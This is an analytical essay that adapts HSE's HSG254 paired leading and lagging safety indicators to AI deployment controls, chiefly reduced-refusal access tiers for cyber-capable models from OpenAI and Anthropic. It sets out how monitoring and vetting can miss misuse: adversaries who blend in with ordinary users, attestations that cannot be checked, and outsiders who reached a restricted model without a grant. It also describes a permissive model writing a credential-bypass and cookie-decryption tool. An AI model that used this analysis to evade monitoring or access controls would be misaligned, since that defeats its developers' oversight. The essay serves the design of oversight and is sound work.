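# Dual-assurance safety indicators and the controls that protect deployed AI systems

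## How HSG254 pairs a leading and a lagging indicator

*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) is a guide to measuring whether the safety controls at a hazardous site still work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, produced it with the Chemical Industries Association, the UK industry's trade body. It is written for senior managers and safety professionals at chemical plants and other sites where one accident could do great damage. Following the guide is voluntary, and HSE says the same model suits other enterprises that need strong assurance about their systems.

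HSG254's main idea is dual assurance, in which managers track two linked indicators for each important safety control. The leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work the control depends on, and the lagging indicator shows how often the control has failed in its purpose. A company that offers a powerful AI model to the public also relies on controls that can decay unnoticed, so dual assurance is a natural candidate for checking them. Whether it would be reliable for that purpose depends on how it works at a chemical site.

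### The fault HSE wanted to correct

Three accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland led to the guide. On 29 May 2000 a damaged underground cable cut power to much of the site. On 7 June an 18-inch steam main burst beside a public road. On 10 June hydrocarbons leaked from the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and the vapour caught fire. Nobody was seriously injured, which HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report, BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003) attributes largely to good fortune. A Scottish court fined two BP companies £1 million in total.

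The pipe fitting that failed at the cracker is an example of hidden decay. Someone had fitted the wrong type of tee-piece in the 1950s and covered it with insulation. Later modifications left the pipework without enough support, and changes in the 1990s made the unit harder to run reliably, so it was shut down and restarted more often. The metal probably failed from fatigue under this combination. None of the figures that managers watched would have shown the problem. BP judged its safety by the rate of injuries that kept people off work, which was very low after BP's efforts to reduce it, but it lacked key indicators for loss of containment, the industry's term for an escape of hazardous material.

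*Key Performance Indicators* (Travers, 2025), a set of slides by an HSE official, summarises research into senior managers' attitudes. The research found that managers had an overwhelming belief in the design of their plants, but no way to discover that controls were deteriorating short of a catastrophic failure. Audits did not provide one, because they concentrated on system design and neglected results.

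A safety indicator can measure the wrong hazard or register a failure too late, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins separates these two faults in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). Writing about a later BP disaster, the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, he points out that the trouble with counting days off work is the first fault, since most injuries come from falls, vehicles and the like. HSE's guide addresses both faults. It directs managers to the hazards of the process itself, and it warns against relying on failure data alone, because chance often decides whether a failed system causes a minor upset or a catastrophe.

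### The terms, applied to one hose

HSE illustrates the method with a site that stores liquid chemicals, including gasoline, styrene and sulphuric acid, in two farms of 80 tanks each. Ships unload at a jetty through flexible hoses, which wear out.

The site guards against this with a programme of inspection and maintenance. That programme is a *risk control system*, HSE's name for the part of a safety management system that deals with a specific risk or activity. Its *desired safety outcome*, meaning what the control is meant to achieve, is that no hazardous liquid escapes unexpectedly because equipment failed. A *leading indicator* is a routine measure of whether people carry out the activities the control depends on as intended. One example is the percentage of maintenance jobs finished on time. A *lagging indicator* counts how often the control fails to achieve its desired safety outcome,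 whether or not anyone was harmed. Here it is the number of unexpected leaks.

If a hose splits and an operator closes the valve before anything ignites, the lagging count still goes up by one. The event is a *near miss*, a control failure that could have led to serious harm but did not.

The *tolerance* is the level at which a deviation in a leading indicator must be reported to senior managers. If the tolerance is 95% of maintenance jobs completed on time, a month at 94% must be reported. Management can also allow no slippage, so that even one late job must be reported. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance.

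HSE takes its model of accidents from the psychologist James Reason. Each control is a barrier with holes in it, and a major accident happens when the holes in several barriers line up. The leading indicator comes from routine checks, which can find a hole before anything passes through it. The lagging indicator records holes that an incident has exposed. Near misses count toward it because they also expose holes. Hopkins describes a near miss as having penetrated some of the barriers but not all.

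These definitions do not always separate leading from lagging indicators clearly. Hopkins finds three sorts of measure among HSE's examples: whether staff did the safety work, how often equipment failed in routine tests, and how often it failed in use. Test failures are hard to classify. HSE's formal definition makes them leading because routine checks reveal them. But HSE also describes leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes, which would make a failed test lagging, since the plant has been running with a defective safeguard. One of HSE's lagging indicators, for alarms, counts failures both in testing and in use.

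In *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, HSE staff Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008) advised companies not to spend much time on whether to label an indicator leading or lagging if its data gave early warning that a control was deteriorating. That seems right for a single measure, but the label matters more for a pair, because two indicators that draw on the same test results can do little to expose each other's gaps.

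### The six steps

Step 1 begins when someone makes the case that the company needs the measures. By the end of it, the company has a champion, usually a team in larger organisations, and senior managers have agreed what information they need. HSE recommends involving employees, who have direct knowledge of how systems deteriorate.

In Step 2 the team decides what the indicators will cover. It reviews the site's existing hazard analysis, incident and near-miss records, and audit and inspection findings. It then chooses a level (one installation, a site or the whole organisation) and lists scenarios with their immediate causes. At the storage site the scenarios include liquid escaping from a tank, fire at the dockside and an explosion in a road tanker, and the causes include wear, corrosion and overfilling. HSE advises keeping the list of indicators short, because busy managers soon lose interest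 in a long one.

Step 3 turns the scenarios into lagging indicators. For each scenario, the team identifies the risk control systems that prevent it or limit its effects. The storage site has ten. The team writes a desired safety outcome for each control and chooses a measure that directly shows whether the control achieves it. The desired outcome of an old control can be hard to state, so HSE suggests asking what would happen without the control. The team should investigate every failure to achieve the outcome. Travers and colleagues later added that the indicator should catch the least serious event that can reasonably be detected, such as an overfilled vessel before there is a spill, so that enough events accumulate to show a trend. The count alone does not show why the control failed.

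The team does not choose leading indicators until Step 4. For each control, it looks for the elements that deliver the intended outcome: the tasks people must get right every time, the parts liable to deteriorate, and the activities people perform most often. It then sets one or more leading indicators for each control and a tolerance for each indicator. The 2006 guide applies tolerances to leading indicators, though Travers and colleagues apply them to lagging ones too.

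There is little point in collecting the numbers unless deviations are followed up. According to Hopkins, the Texas City refinery, for example, counted its losses of containment, which rose from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004, but the figure did not matter to BP.

In step 5, the company uses the chosen indicators and tolerances to produce a regular report, ideally on a single sheet, with each lagging indicator next to the leading indicators that support it. HSE found that companies usually already hold the necessary data for quality control or business efficiency. One person should gather it and raise the alarm when a result falls outside its tolerance.

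In Step 6, senior managers review the accumulated results and decide whether the controls are working, whether the tolerances are too lenient or too strict, and whether the indicators still match the site's main risks. New processes, changes to the plant or the loss of experienced staff can make an old indicator meaningless.

HSG254 has been influential, but there is limited evidence that its paired indicators prevent accidents. After Texas City, an independent review panel under James Baker recommended that BP develop leading and lagging indicators and consider HSE's examples. By 2008, HSE expected operators of the highest-hazard sites to have these indicators or be developing them. Yet Travers and colleagues could report only informal feedback from companies. The feedback was very positive, but much of the benefit had come while companies were devising the indicators and spotting weak layers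 of protection. HSE had not yet established how large the gains were or whether they justified the work.

### Inspection and maintenance, worked through

HSE's full treatment of the hose-and-tank control begins with five desired safety outcomes:

- no unexpected loss of containment because hoses, couplings, pumps, valves, flanges, fixed pipes, bulk tanks or instruments fail;
- no unexpected loss of containment because tank vents block;
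- no fire or explosion from static electricity;
- no fire or explosion from faulty or damaged electrical equipment in hazardous areas;
- fire detection and fire-fighting equipment that is available and in good condition.

Each outcome yields one candidate lagging indicator. Each of the four critical elements yields a candidate leading indicator: a suitable specification of what to inspect and how often, inspection of safety-critical equipment within the set period, timely repairs that meet the design standard, and a log of findings that lets staff look for trends. The team then has to cut these nine candidates to at most three, because HSE allows each control one lagging indicator and up to two leading ones.

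| Candidate | Kind | Decision | HSE's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected losses of containment from equipment failure | Lagging | Keep | Covers the widest range of equipment, where most problems are likely |
| Losses of containment from blocked tank vents | Lagging | Discard | The count of bulk tank failures can capture these |
| Fires or explosions from static | Lagging | Discard | Hard to be certain that static was the cause; rare, and an incident investigation can pick them up |
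| Fires or explosions from faulty electrical equipment | Lagging | Discard | Too rare for the count to be of much use |
| Fires or explosions where fire equipment failed to work as designed | Lagging | Discard | Rare, and fits better under emergency arrangements |
| Percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested | Leading | Keep | Shows how reliable the equipment is and opens the way to asking why it failed |
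| Percentage of inspections completed to schedule | Leading | Discard | In frequent use, but further from the desired outcome than equipment performance |
| Percentage of maintenance actions completed on time | Leading | Keep | Gives a picture of the backlog of known faults |
| Percentage of fault trending done to schedule | Leading | Discard | May not give good assurance that anyone is fixing the reliability problems |

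The final "pair" contains three indicators: the number of unexpected leaks, the percentage of equipment that passes inspection or testing, and the percentage of repairs finished on time. HSE sets nine lagging and fifteen leading indicators for the whole site. The tenth control, earth bonding, has no indicators of its own because inspection and maintenance already covers it.

The reasons in the right-hand column follow from a set of questions HSE gives for the final choice. One of them is "would you know when this had happened?", and the static indicator fails it. The electrical indicator is dropped because a count that stays at zero for years cannot show whether a control is getting better or worse. Hopkins's general rule for such cases is to count failures in use where they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, and otherwise to move back up the chain of causes only as far as necessary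 to find something countable. Both approaches make sense at a site where pumps and hoses fail fairly often, but they leave the rarest and least visible failures out of the routine figures, and these may be among the most serious.

The decision to drop "inspections completed to schedule" as an indicator is open to a more practical objection. Hopkins supports part of the reasoning, since a company can test everything on time and still find that many items fail. But HSE also argues that the equipment-performance figure makes the schedule figure unnecessary, because staff can only obtain it by doing the scheduled inspections. That is true only if the percentage covers everything that was due. Suppose 200 items are due for inspection, the crew inspects 120 of them, and 114 perform to specification. The result is 95% of the items inspected but only 57% of the items due, and the condition of the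 other 80 is unknown. A site that keeps HSE's final selection therefore needs to report the number due alongside the percentage that passed.

### When the two indicators disagree

Dual assurance is supposed to come from comparing the two indicators. HSE describes two kinds of mismatch between them in paragraphs 68 and 69 of the guide and in an accompanying table. With the two cases where the indicators agree, there are four combinations.

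| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | How HSE reads the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Good | The leading indicators are probably too far from the critical control: the site is measuring in the wrong place |
| Good | Poor | The control is probably ineffective: staff are doing the wrong thing |
| Good | Good | Assurance that the control is operating as intended |
| Poor | Poor | No special diagnosis; both results need following up |

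HSE uses induction training as its example of measuring in the wrong place. A site may fall behind on inductions with no effect on safety, because safety depends on whether the people who transfer chemicals are competent at that task. The opposite mismatch would occur if every jetty hose passed its inspection but hoses kept bursting. The inspectors may be examining the outer cover while the lining wears away. Doing more of the same inspections would improve the leading indicator without reducing leaks.

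The poor leading result and good lagging result in the top row may be the early warning the site wanted, since HSE expects leading indicators to change first. HSE says only that the leading indicator is "likely" to be badly placed, so a manager who replaced it every time would discard warnings. To tell the cases apart, a manager can ask how directly the activity affects the outcome. Late inductions may have little to do with leaks, but a growing backlog of hose repairs probably does affect them.

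Two good results do not prompt such an inquiry. In paragraph 41, HSE states that the strong link between the indicators provides dual assurance that the company is managing the risk effectively. That inference rests on several assumptions, including that somebody would notice and record a failure.

### Safety cases and the four deployment controls

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Grangemouth's closest equivalent was the safety report for the catalytic cracker, in which BP stated that the controls were adequate to prevent a major accident. HSE found this claim unjustified, and probably partly unjustified even when BP made it in 1997, because the unit was less reliable than BP claimed. BP also had not used the report as an audit tool to check the claims in it. Indicators can supply some of the evidence that a safety case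 still holds after it is written.

A developer (a company that trains an AI model and offers access to it) would want the same kind of evidence about its deployment controls, the risk control systems around a model in use. Four of these controls have rough counterparts among HSE's examples: permits to work, alarms, plant change and emergency arrangements.

- Access tiers determine who may use which of a model's capabilities, and on what conditions.
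- Usage enforcement detects and stops forbidden uses by people who already have access.
- Model update management governs how the developer assesses, approves and releases changes to a model that people are already using.
- Incident response covers what the developer does to contain a failure, limit the harm and correct the cause.

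## What the pairing takes for granted

For two good results to show that a control works, certain assumptions about the control, the hazard and the company's records must hold. HSE states some of these assumptions and leaves others implicit. Six of them matter for a deployed AI model. An assumption can hold when a company designs its indicators and later fail without changing the numbers, so it helps to know what observation would show each one to be false. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2015) builds a method on this idea in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak.

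### Assumption 1: controls decay slowly

HSE states that all systems deteriorate over time if nobody checks them, but it does not say how fast. The reader has to infer that they deteriorate slowly compared with the interval between checks, since otherwise an indicator could not give early warning.

Suppose a weakness becomes detectable on one day and dangerous D days later. The company takes a reading every T days and needs R days to report and fix the problem. A reading helps only if it falls within the first D − R days. If the weakness is equally likely to become detectable at any point between readings, the chance of a useful warning is (D − R)/T, limited to between 0 and 1. With monthly readings (T = 30) and two weeks to respond (R = 14), a hose that wears out over a year will show up in time. A control that goes from sound to dangerous in three weeks gives useful warning in only 7 cases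 out of 30, or 23%, and one that collapses in a day gives none.

Many major accidents fit the slow pattern. Leveson describes organisations that drift towards higher risk as people relax safeguards under pressure from other goals. Her example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released toxic gas in 1984. The plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the alarm threshold to match. Two years before the release, an audit had found that alarms and other safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but nobody made sure the plant fixed them.

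For a given control, the assumption is false if results keep going from within tolerance to serious failure with no poor reading in between.

### Assumption 2: hazards do not adapt to the control

HSE lists several ways that a pipeline or tank can fail: wear, corrosion, damage, too much or too little pressure, and fire or explosion. The storage site's list also includes overfilling and other accidental releases. Some of the underlying causes are human errors, such as leaving a valve open or sending a transfer down the wrong line, but none involves a person trying to get past the control.

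HSE's method assumes that hazards do not change in response to controls, although HSE does not say so. A valve does not corrode faster because inspectors have stopped looking at it, and a careless operator does not seek out the one tank without an alarm. Last month's performance is therefore a fair guide to next month's. The assumption would be false if a company strengthened one check and attempts at misuse moved to whatever it checked least. It would also be false if people who had been refused could easily retry with variations until one worked.

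In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, and they cite earlier work that found significant differences between the two. That is a reason not to apply HSE's list unchanged to deliberate misuse. That reason is weaker for hazards with no adversary, such as a faulty update.

Leveson's broader criticism of HSE's guide and similar industry documents is that most of them treat accidents as linear chains of events that begin with a failed component, and so overlook indirect interactions and wider organisational causes. This is slightly unfair to HSE, whose ten controls include communication and staff competence. But HSE's team does work back from a list of immediate causes, so a cause missing from the list is unlikely to get an indicator.

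### Assumption 3: someone sees the failure and can trace it to a control

The first half of this assumption is explicit in HSE's question "would you know when this had happened?", which ruled out the count of static fires. The second half requires more inference. HSE says the event should be attributable to a failing in the control, but also accepts that controls overlap and does not explain how to divide responsibility for an event among them.

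At the storage site, three of the nine lagging indicators count product transfers that do not go as planned. One covers errors by staff who lack the necessary knowledge, another covers unclear or incorrect procedures, and the third covers breakdowns in communication. Suppose a new operator with out-of-date instructions mishears a message from the jetty and pumps styrene into the wrong tank. An investigator could add the event to one count or to all three. Counting it three times is defensible, because HSE's wording for some other indicators is that the control "was found to be a contributory factor", but a single event then makes three controls look worse. Counting it once makes two of the controls look better than they are.

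An easy way to test for this kind of disagreement is to give two investigators the same reports and compare their answers. An audit or outside complaint that revealed failures missing from the count would be more serious evidence against the assumption. The count might then be falling only because the detection probability, the chance that someone notices and records a failure, is falling.

### Assumption 4: small failures share causes with disasters

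HSE is open about this assumption, since it bases its case for counting near misses on the role of chance. Safety researchers call the underlying idea the common cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents come about in similar ways.

If a site has 20 leaks a year and one leak in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.02 a year, and halving the leaks halves it to 0.01. But if catastrophes can also start without producing a small leak, at a rate of 0.03 a year, then halving the leak indicator cuts the total risk by only a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04 catastrophes a year.

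The evidence on the hypothesis is mixed. Hale argues in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* that it is only partly true that a company can prevent major accidents by studying minor ones. Railway data are more favourable. Wright found "qualified support" for the hypothesis in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger and found the same pattern of causes in the accidents as in the near misses. Both kinds of event in that study began with the same mistake, so the match is not very surprising. HSE's version is closer to the railway case than to the general belief Hale criticises, because HSE counts failures of a control that guards against major incidents, not ordinary falls and cuts.

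The assumption would be false for a control if investigations of its serious failures kept finding causes that rarely appeared in its small failures. The explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia is an in-between case. Hopkins describes an unusual cold-temperature incident that came before it. The company should have treated the incident as a warning, but an event that odd would never have been on a list of things to count.

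*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, also draws on the safety-engineering view that organisations can often avoid catastrophes if they learn from near misses. But organisations can only learn this way if the small failures come first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that some harms, such as a biological weapon built with AI help, could be irreversible or so large that they leave little chance to learn by trial and error.

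### Assumption 5: the system stays the same long enough to compare counts

HSE never states this, but the reader can infer it from the advice to show trends and to review the scope of the indicators "every few years". If a site stored different chemicals in different tanks every month, a fall in leaks from one month to the next would be weak evidence of better maintenance.

Hopkins describes a "zoom effect" that makes the problem worse. An industry has enough deaths each year to calculate a rate, but a single site may go many years without a death. Dividing the record into short periods has the same effect, so a developer that replaces its model every few weeks may never collect enough failures from one version to calculate a rate.

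Test results can also be hard to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that small differences in prompting and implementation can change the results of AI evaluations, which complicates comparisons across models and over time. A company can directly check the assumption that its results are comparable by leaving the control unchanged, repeating last quarter's test on this quarter's system, and seeing whether the failure rate has changed by more than chance would explain. If it has, the two quarters' counts are not measuring the same thing.

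UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, has a partial remedy. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires developers to link each indicator's data to the configuration item it came from. This lets them tell which counts are comparable, but it doesn't increase the number of events in each count.

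### Assumption 6: the company already holds the data

HSE presents this as a finding from experience, and it is reasonable for a site where the tanks, hoses and operators are all in one place. It would be false if completing a pair of indicators required a fact that only a customer or a victim knew, or that nobody had recorded.

Collecting a lot of data does not guarantee useful indicators. Travers (2025), in *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, reports that most UK companies had little or no experience of setting indicators for major hazards. They tended to overuse measures from other parts of the business and set 50 to 100 of them. They also wanted a ready-made list for their type of business, without first analysing their own risks. Leveson gives a more extreme example. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of *Columbia*, and none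 of them helped to predict it.

Data can also become less reliable once a company attaches consequences to them. Hopkins warns that managers then have an incentive to manage the indicator itself. If it measures how many people have had training, they can in good conscience shorten the course and train more people. Understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty, so Hopkins regards failure counts as the safer measure.

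A further problem for AI developers is that much of what they need to know about happens in other companies' products. Ziosi and colleagues find that information about where organisations have deployed models is limited, and that researchers often have to reconstruct it from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries. Companies record how people use the resulting applications, but inconsistently and rarely to a common standard.

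### The case for the method

HSE's method is more flexible than a list of its assumptions suggests. HSE says no single system suits every need, and its web page for the guide, updated in August 2025, still offers the model to other kinds of enterprise. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Enhancing workplace safety* recommends the guide to workplaces outside the major-hazard industries. Feakins and colleagues are cautious about security but argue that methods from established safety-critical industries can carry over to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They are writing about safety cases, but their reasoning also applies to the indicators that supply evidence for those cases.

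The guide also contains ways to relax several of the assumptions. One is to count failures found in testing, as HSE does for alarms. This eases Assumption 3, because a tester who raises the level in a tank knows the alarm should sound and will notice if it doesn't. Tests can also supply the repeated events that Assumption 5 needs, provided they resemble real use.

HSE deals with Assumption 1 by asking how susceptible each critical element is to rapid deterioration. A site can read a fast-changing indicator more often, and HSE expects it to continue its audits and workplace inspections alongside the indicators. A weekly count is available sooner than an annual one, but it is much harder to interpret. A site with 24 leaks a year, occurring independently, will see no leaks in about 63% of weeks. If the underlying rate doubles, it will still see none in about 40% of weeks.

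HSE drops indicators for events too rare to count, which at least avoids presenting a row of zeros as evidence of safety. But this depends on someone judging correctly which events are rare, and Leveson warns that selecting by likelihood can lead companies to overlook unlikely events. She cites the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, which were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000.

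*Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems* offers some evidence that indicators of this general kind would have helped. It concludes that BP could have foreseen the Texas City explosion by using indicators for its preventive barriers and monitoring organisational factors. However, choosing the right barriers is easier after an accident than before one. In workplace safety more broadly, YHEC (2024), a research consultancy in York, reports that researchers have struggled to find significant relationships between leading indicators and outcomes.

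No published work appears to apply HSG254 to an AI system. The closest work uses other frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for developers to set key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators for their safeguards. UL 4600 is closer to dual assurance. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, it recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with lagging results and recalibrating the leading metrics. Applying HSE's paired indicators to the four deployment controls therefore tests the method analytically rather than documenting its use.

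## Access tiers compared with permits to work

On a chemical site, nobody should weld beside a fuel tank without a permit to work, a document that authorises one dangerous job and sets out its hazards and precautions. An access tier similarly permits people the developer has vetted to use an AI model in ways that the developer refuses to everyone else.

The best-documented tiers of 2026 are for computer security. A security team that finds a flaw in its own software may need to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in) to prove that the flaw is real and the repair works, but a criminal wants the same program. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic cites this overlap as its reason for blocking most cybersecurity work on its general models while letting vetted professionals do more.

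### From application to removal

The details differ between developers, but a grant of access goes through roughly six steps:

1. A person or organisation applies for the tier that fits its work.
2. The developer checks the applicant's identity.
3. The applicant agrees to terms that restrict the model to approved uses.
4. The developer opens a model with fewer refusals, either by removing filters from its ordinary model or by offering a version trained to refuse less.
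5. The developer monitors what the user does.
6. The developer later renews, changes or removes the grant.

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The last step, ending access, is the least clearly described in public. When OpenAI reorganised its tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it listed identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations, but gave no expiry date for access. HSE, by contrast, treats a time limit as a critical element of a permit.

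### OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's short list

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a defender or an attacker, and that restrictions had therefore hindered people working in good faith. The programme still prohibited approved users from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

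By May, OpenAI had three access levels, which it compared in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). The default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, also prepared the live test.

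In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around OpenAI's general-purpose models, for defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security testing. OpenAI published the share of requests that each combination of tier and model answers in an internal test of advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

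| Model and access | Advanced requests answered |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test leaves out the routine defensive work Blue is meant for, which is the only reason Blue looks almost useless here. The gap between Blue and Red matters more for safety. Someone whom OpenAI wrongly approves for Red gets answers to about 63 times as many of these requests as an ordinary user. For Red users, the model's own refusals no longer back up the approval decision, so a vetting mistake has worse consequences. The answer rates don't reveal such mistakes, because they measure how much access a grant gives, not whether the right people have it.

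On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, would initially go only to eleven partner organisations and just over 40 others, under the name *Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later OpenAI set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted the two approaches and described OpenAI's as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

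The two companies have since moved closer together. Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). It still withheld general release because, it said, no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026).

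OpenAI also has a short list within Daybreak Red. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a small group of Red customers got the newest model first, in November, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. By default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved.

### The permit pair and its literal translation

HSE sets one lagging and two leading indicators for permits to work. Each has a fairly direct counterpart for an access tier.

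| | Permit to work | Access tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired safety outcome | High-risk maintenance causes no damage or injury | People with reduced-refusal access use it only for approved purposes |
| Leading indicator | Percentage of permits that adequately specify hazards, risks and control measures | Percentage of grants with every required check complete |
| Leading indicator | Percentage of work that follows the permit's conditions | Percentage of sampled use that falls within the stated purpose |
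| Lagging indicator | Incidents where plant or equipment could be damaged because high-risk maintenance was not controlled | Number of grants that led to prohibited use |

HSE expects a site to take the leading measures on a sample. Its lagging indicator includes the words "could be damaged", so near misses count. The AI version should therefore include prohibited use that the developer stopped before anyone was hurt.

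HSE considered two more leading indicators and dropped them. One was whether the site had properly defined which jobs need a permit. HSE judged this a one-off task, unlikely to deteriorate. The other was the percentage of permits that specify a time period, which HSE thought less critical than authorisation before the work starts.

Neither reason applies well to AI access. OpenAI has redrawn its tiers repeatedly in 2026 and, by Riley's count, released four cyber-specific models, so the definition of what a grant permits can go out of date within months. Approval can also stay in place while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* says customers can call a fixed name that points to its most advanced cyber models. An access grant may also outlast the project or employee that justified it, whereas a permit for one welding job ends with the job. A developer that adopted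 HSE's final selection would leave out two measures it probably needs more than a chemical site does.

### What complete paperwork proves

The percentage of grants with complete checks is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has 2,000 grants and requires four things in each file: proof of identity, a hardware security key, a signed statement about authorised use and a record of the approved purpose. If 1,980 files contain all four, the indicator is 99%. A fall to 94% would be a useful sign that staff were rushing approvals. This could easily happen in a fast-growing programme, and in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

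A file can be complete but unsound. Under HSE's wording, someone must judge whether a permit describes the hazards *adequately*, and the literal translation omits that judgement. Some checks also rely on the applicant's word. In May, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resisted phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal login details. Most such statements are presumably true, but a file containing a false one would still count as complete. A second team could recheck a random sample of approved applicants without seeing the first decision, and report how many it would approve. This would take more work than counting forms, but it would be closer to what HSE asks for.

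A single grant can also cover many people. Accenture, IBM and other companies can build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services, according to *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, an article on the news site it-daily. Their customers do not automatically get direct access to the models. The developer has vetted the partner, but the reason for a particular job may come from a client the developer has never checked, so one complete file for a consulting firm is weak evidence about hundreds of separate jobs.

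### When permitted and prohibited use look alike

A supervisor on a chemical site can walk over to the job and check whether the fitter has isolated the pipe as the permit requires. In security work, the fact that determines whether a request is legitimate is often outside the conversation. In OpenAI's May example, a user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to try an exploit on a named website. The request was a routine test if the site's owner had agreed to it and an attack if not, but the wording would be the same either way.

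In a harder case from OpenAI's August examples, the user asked for a tool that gets past the prompts guarding stored passwords on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three combinations in the table of answer rates refused. The tool could help a red team show a client how exposed its laptops are, or help a thief take over accounts.

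OpenAI has said that broader access depends on greater confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check establishes only who the user is. The customer or the target system's owner knows the rest, so it is wrong to assume that the company already holds the data for the second leading indicator.

That indicator might reveal little about misuse. Suppose 5 of the 2,000 grants are being misused, and reviewers check how every grant is used. They recognise 80% of the misuse but wrongly flag 2% of the legitimate users. They would then flag 4 misused grants and about 40 legitimate ones, and the indicator would read 97.8%. If misuse doubled to 10 grants, the indicator would fall only to 97.6%, a smaller change than a slightly stricter reviewer could cause.

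In practice the developer would check a sample, as HSE suggests. A random sample of 100 grants has only a 23% chance of including any of the five misused ones. Sampling works for permits because ordinary sloppiness tends to be widespread and site managers want to know the general standard of work. Sampling is a poor way to find a few people who are trying to look like ordinary users. Reviewing the riskiest accounts first would find more of them, but the result would no longer estimate the standard across the whole tier.

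A developer also cannot solve the problem just by approving fewer people. The lagging indicator would fall to zero if nobody had access, much as a site could avoid welding accidents by never repairing anything. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, suffered a break-in in July 2026. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, and that Daybreak Blue was meant to fix this gap (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). A fair set of indicators would therefore also count legitimate defenders whom the tier refused or kept waiting, which HSE's pair of permit indicators has no equivalent for.

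### People who reach the model without a grant

The literal lagging indicator counts access grants that went wrong, so it misses people who gained access without a grant. A small group of outsiders did this with Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web, which drew on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. By then they had been using it regularly for two weeks, which they proved to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, added that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, that the group still had access, and that it had not used the model for cyberattacks.

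Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. That wording suggests Anthropic may have learned of the problem from the journalists. The public learned of it from them, and only because the group chose to show what it had.

Both indicators could have looked good during those two weeks, though this is a reconstruction because Anthropic has not published any such figures. Anthropic had about 50 participating organisations and could have had a complete file on each. If those organisations kept to defensive work, all the sampled use would have been within its stated purpose. The number of grants that led to prohibited use would have been zero, because the group had no grant. HSE would read these results together as assurance.

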